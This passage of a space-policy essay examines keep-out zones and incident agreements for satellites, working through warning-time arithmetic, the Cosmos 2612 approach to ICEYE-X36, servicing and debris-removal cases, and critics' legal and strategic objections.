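Dangerous encounters became less common after 1972, and naval historians usually give the agreement some of the credit, though its effect is hard to separate from the general thaw in relations at the time. Captains already knew the international rules for avoiding collisions, so the agreement mostly required them to follow those rules near a rival. The navies sent complaints directly to each other and kept them out of the newspapers. The agreement could not stop a government that wanted a collision. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over territorial waters.

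Some of this would carry over to orbit. States could promise not to shine lasers at each other's satellites or release objects near them, and their space commands could meet every year to discuss incidents. A counterpart to the 1973 protocol would cover commercial satellites such as ICEYE-X36.

Other parts of the agreement would not carry over well. Unlike a ship, a satellite cannot stop, and it usually cannot replace the propellant it uses to dodge. Captains can see and signal each other, but a satellite's operators may not learn of a visitor until hours after it arrives. A ship that causes a collision endangers its own crew, whereas the owner of an uncrewed inspection satellite risks only hardware. Lookouts can see a gun turret turn, but observers on the ground cannot see where a satellite's camera points. There are also no established rules about who gives way in orbit. The agreement had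 only two parties, and a version for orbit would need to add at least China and some arrangement for companies.

### How much warning would a zone give?

A keep-out zone is useful only if the owner learns of an intruder in time to respond. If the zone extends 1 km from the satellite, a craft that crosses the edge and approaches at 1 m/s arrives in about 17 minutes, while one approaching at 10 m/s arrives in 100 seconds.

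This straight-line arithmetic holds only for times much shorter than an orbit. ICEYE-X36 orbits the Earth about every 95 minutes. If a craft 1 km behind it on the same orbit pushed off straight towards it at 10 m/s and then coasted, it would miss by about 110 m, which a small correction could fix. At 1 m/s, it would not arrive. After 17 minutes, it would be about 990 m above X36's level and still 760 m behind, according to the equations of relative motion, so it would be farther away than when it started. To arrive on time, it would have to keep thrusting downwards, which takes about 2.2 m/s of extra delta-v, or set off at about 1.1 m/s aimed some 50 degrees below the target. Seventeen minutes is still a realistic warning time, but only if the pilot or computer controlling the approaching craft allows for the orbit.

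Over several hours, the closing speed depends on the height difference between the orbits. The table shows how far a craft would travel towards X36 between two updates of its published orbit. Buitrago Montenegro found that these updates were typically 6.4 hours apart for X36 and 8 for Cosmos 2612, with occasional gaps of about a day.

| Average closing speed | Height below the target | Distance covered in 8 hours | Distance covered in 24 hours |
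|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.6 km | 29 km | 86 km |
| 4 m/s | 2.4 km | 115 km | 346 km |
| 10 m/s | 6.1 km | 288 km | 864 km |

Cosmos 2612 made most of its final approach at about 4 m/s. At that speed, a zone monitored with public orbit data would have to extend more than 100 km in each direction along the track for one update, at the typical interval, to come after an intruder entered and before it reached the satellite. A 1 km zone monitored this way would be almost useless, because the intruder could reach the satellite about four minutes after entering.

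Published orbits are even less reliable when an intruder fires its engine. On the morning of 16 October, the latest orbit for Cosmos 2612 had it overtaking X36 and ending up about 100 km ahead. The next orbit, dated nine and a half hours later, put it about 3 km behind. An operator relying on public data would have expected Cosmos 2612 to pass X36, but it was braking to stay nearby.

Better tracking of both satellites would help, and an owner can improve the tracking of its own satellite without outside help. If ICEYE knew its satellite's position exactly, the error in the satellites' relative position after six hours without burns would fall from 0.44 km to 0.32 km, the error that comes from Cosmos 2612's orbit. Reducing the remaining error would require more frequent observations of Cosmos 2612, from commercial radars or from a sensor on the protected satellite. An onboard sensor would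 also observe Cosmos 2612 between passes over ground stations.

Short warning times pressure operators to let software respond. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* imagines a missile warning satellite in GEO with only seconds to dodge an attacker, and attributes the short time partly to a "massive" signal delay. The round-trip delay is about a quarter of a second, so it is a poor reason to take people out of the decision. Late detection is a better reason, but earlier detection would give people time to decide.

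### Zones in GEO and in low orbit

GEO suits zones fairly well. Satellites there mostly keep to fixed positions along one ring, and a visitor usually drifts in slowly. Luch moved towards Athena-Fidus at about 0.9 degrees a day, so it would have taken more than five hours to cross 0.2 degrees. Telescopes can watch the same stretch of the belt for a whole night. But Johnson and colleagues warn that two objects several kilometres apart can be very hard to distinguish from the ground, so telescopes can monitor the edge of a large zone better than its centre. A faster intruder would also get through. A satellite crossing the belt in an orbit tilted by 4.6 degrees, as SJ-21's was in late 2025, would cover 148 km in about ten minutes.

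The belt is also too crowded for a strict 0.2-degree rule. Athena-Fidus sat at 37.8 degrees east and its ordinary neighbour, Pakistan's communications satellite Paksat-1R, at 38.0 degrees. Luch also moved to 38.0 degrees, at the edge of the zone that Chow suggests. It came within a few kilometres of Paksat-1R, closer than it came to Athena-Fidus. France complained publicly about Luch but not about Paksat-1R. A zone would therefore need exceptions for established neighbours, and owners would have to agree on them before an unfamiliar satellite arrived.

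Zones defined only by distance would work poorly in low orbit. Low orbit holds most of the more than 15,000 active satellites that OODA Loop's *New Space Challenges* (2026) counts as of mid-April 2026, and their paths cross at several kilometres per second. At such speeds, a 200 m gap can close in milliseconds, according to Beijing Review (2025). Satellites would constantly violate the zones by accident. The zones would also give no useful warning of a fast attack, since an object closing at 10 km/s crosses 50 km in five seconds.

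A rule for low orbit would have to combine distance with speed and duration. It could, for example, forbid an operator to keep a spacecraft within 50 km of a foreign satellite for more than three hours at a relative speed below 10 m/s. Chance crossings would not break the rule, but states would have to exempt satellites that fly in formation or drift together after a shared launch. Cosmos 2612 would have broken this rule, but it would have been only about 5 km from X36 when the three hours ended. A shorter limit would give more warning but would also catch more satellites that were drifting harmlessly.

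Another option is to require an explanation when a satellite matches a foreign satellite's orbital plane. This fits Samson's point that the delta-v behind an approach often matters more than the distance. Such a rule would have applied to Cosmos 2612 five months before its visit. But a satellite can match another's plane without approaching it closely. In August 2022, US Space Command called Russia's Cosmos 2558 "dangerous and irresponsible" for following the American spy satellite USA 326. According to The Space Review, the two would periodically come within 60 to 70 km of each other in altitude, and Cosmos 2558 was not in a proximity orbit. The United States has sent its own inspection satellites much closer than that to foreign satellites.

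In *Stalkers in Space*, Chow proposes applying his limit in GEO first. He would also bar satellites under 500 kg from GEO and medium orbits so that a state could not hide shadowing spacecraft among them. He leaves the rules for low orbit open, to be decided together with questions such as which satellites there need protection at all.

### Three cases

#### A servicing mission with consent

A consent rule would clearly allow MEV-1's docking with Intelsat 901, because both owners had agreed to it. A keep-out zone would too, since Intelsat could waive its own. A consent rule can also work when an operation isn't publicly explained. In July 2018, China's SJ-17 approached Chinasat 1C, a Chinese satellite that had drifted out of position, and left once Chinasat 1C was back in place. China never confirmed that this was a repair visit, but no foreign owner's consent was needed because both satellites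 were Chinese.

Chow's limit applies to peaceful spacecraft as well as weapons, and the 2018 treaty proposal does not exempt approaches that the satellite's owner has invited. A foreign company with contracts to service five American satellites at once could therefore exceed the limit. An exemption for consent would be easy to add, but it would have to require proof, because an attacker could also claim to have been invited.

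If a servicer went beyond what its client had agreed to, for example by photographing a part that the contract excluded, the client could sue or complain to the state that licensed the mission. A neighbour whose zone the servicer had entered would have a separate complaint, which the client's consent would not settle.

#### Removing another state's debris

A consent rule is also clear about capture, since the launching state still owns its debris, but it is less clear about inspection. ADRAS-J flew around a Japanese rocket stage for a Japanese customer, but a similar survey of a dead Russian stage would harm nobody and might help prevent a collision. States could allow inspection of dead objects after public notice and still require consent to touch them.

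Some debris has no known owner. Johnson and colleagues point out that an operator cannot get consent if nobody can establish whose object it is. A workable rule would need a default, such as a waiting period in which any state could come forward.

Refusals could seriously hinder debris removal. Chow estimates that keeping debris from increasing would require removing about two dozen large objects a year, although more than half of that figure is his rough extrapolation from a study of far fewer satellites. Many of the largest dead rocket stages in low orbit are Soviet or Russian, so a strict consent rule would give Russia a veto over much of the work. If a company removed a stage without permission, the owner could protest or claim compensation but would struggle to show much loss. Its better argument would be that the next object taken without consent might be a working satellite.

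#### Cosmos 2612 and ICEYE-X36

Cosmos 2612's approach to X36 would almost certainly have broken a consent rule, because ICEYE is very unlikely to have agreed to it. It would also have broken a distance rule with a limit of 5 km or 25 km. Cosmos 2612 spent 57 hours within 25 km of X36 and 41 hours within 5 km, both far longer than any plausible tracking error could explain. A breach of a 500 m limit would have been open to dispute, because no one can tell from the public data whether Cosmos 2612 came that close.

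The approach would have been legal under Chow's limit because only one Russian satellite came close to one American-owned satellite. Chow would treat a pre-emptive strike below the limit as aggression. Even a campaign against ICEYE's whole fleet might stay below the limit, because Chow counts satellites by country. If ICEYE's branches in different countries owned different satellites, a state could shadow several of them without exceeding the limit for any one country.

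A rule modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement would depend on whether an approach was safe. Eckel reports in *US Accuses Russia Of 'Deliberately Reckless' Move With Military Satellite Flyby* that American officials publicly accused Russia of threatening the satellite. Russia could reply that Cosmos 2612 moved slowly and apparently touched nothing. But if its engine had failed near X36, it could have stayed within 5 km for three days or more, whereas a safer path would have carried it away. An annual meeting of the two space commands would be a good place to discuss this.

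Deciding what should follow a breach is harder. In May, Suess wrote for RUSI that the options for protecting X36 were limited, and that Russia might expect NATO not to invoke its mutual defence clause over a commercial satellite. Li warned just before the approach that the West had to be ready to respond forcefully to an attack. A rule would have given ICEYE and the American government a reason to demand an explanation when Cosmos 2612 crossed the line, and other governments a simple standard for judging the answer, but it would not have made the West ready to respond with force.

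### What critics say

The most basic legal objection to a keep-out zone is that it takes possession of part of space, which the Outer Space Treaty forbids. Johnson and colleagues consider such zones poorly grounded in current law, because a state controls its own satellite but not the space around it. They also know of no state that has called a close approach to its satellite illegal. Chow replies that a satellite's owner would claim no sovereignty over the zone. He would write the zones into the convention on registering satellites and let others pass through them, much as ships have a right of innocent passage through territorial waters.

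This reply works for a zone that states have agreed on, especially if entering it only creates a duty to explain. It is weaker for a zone that one state declares and enforces alone, because innocent passage limits the power a coastal state already has over its own waters, and a state has no such power over the space around its satellite.

Another worry is that a zone would make spying legal anywhere outside it. Johnson and colleagues accept that a zone would probably not stop an inspector from waiting just beyond its edge. But a listening satellite that had to move back from 12.5 km, Luch's closest distance to Athena-Fidus, to 148 km would receive a signal about 140 times weaker, and a camera's pictures would be about 12 times coarser. A larger antenna or telescope could make up for some of this loss.

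Chow's right to act first raises the most serious objections. Elbridge Colby, who wrote a 2016 study of American space strategy, argued that relying heavily on pre-emption could force a president to strike early in a crisis. Chow replies that he would allow strikes only against the shadowing spacecraft, and only when their number exceeded a limit announced in peacetime, so everyone would know who the aggressor was. Anyone could count the spacecraft before and after a strike, which would make it hard to invent a pretext.

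Counts could still be disputed. A government looking for an excuse could cite a computed distance as unreliable as Orbital Radar's 26 m figure, and rivals would need better data to refute it. A published limit could also make a crisis worse, because a state that had exceeded it would know its spacecraft might be attacked and would have a reason to use those spacecraft first.

The proposed weapon adds to this danger. In 2015, Chow suggested in Defense News that the United States adapt some ballistic missiles to disable shadowing spacecraft while creating as little debris as possible. On the usual transfer path, a missile would take more than five hours to climb from low orbit to GEO, and the other side could see it coming and attack before it arrived. Any debris from a hit would start out close to the satellites the missile was meant to protect. Chow also argues that referring the matter to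 the United Nations would take too long once the spacecraft were in place. But in GEO, the spacecraft would normally need hours or days to get into position, which leaves some time to demand publicly that they stop.

Bodyguard satellites are a less drastic way to enforce a zone. Johnson and colleagues describe a bodyguard in an orbit slightly tilted from the inspector's, so that the inspector risks a collision if it comes too close. The bodyguard might keep visitors away, but it would break any rule that requires spacecraft to stay clear of one another, unless the rule made an exception for defenders.

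The largest obstacle is political, because the major powers all want to inspect one another's satellites. Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neither the United States nor France had publicly shown interest in keep-out zones. NPEC's *Securing Our Military Satellites Against Shadowing Spacecraft*, however, reports that France announced that it wanted them, along with bodyguard satellites. Chow counts a 2021 memorandum by the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, as support for the zones because it calls for states to "maintain safe separation". This reads too much into the phrase, since an operator can keep a safe separation without accepting keep-out zones.

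A limit on shadowing would be easier for the major powers to accept than a consent rule. The United States, Russia and China could each keep inspecting a few of the others' satellites at a time, and Chow argues that the United States would lose little because it does not need to make many close approaches at once. But the limit would not protect a small country with a single communications satellite, because a rival could shadow that satellite without exceeding the limit.
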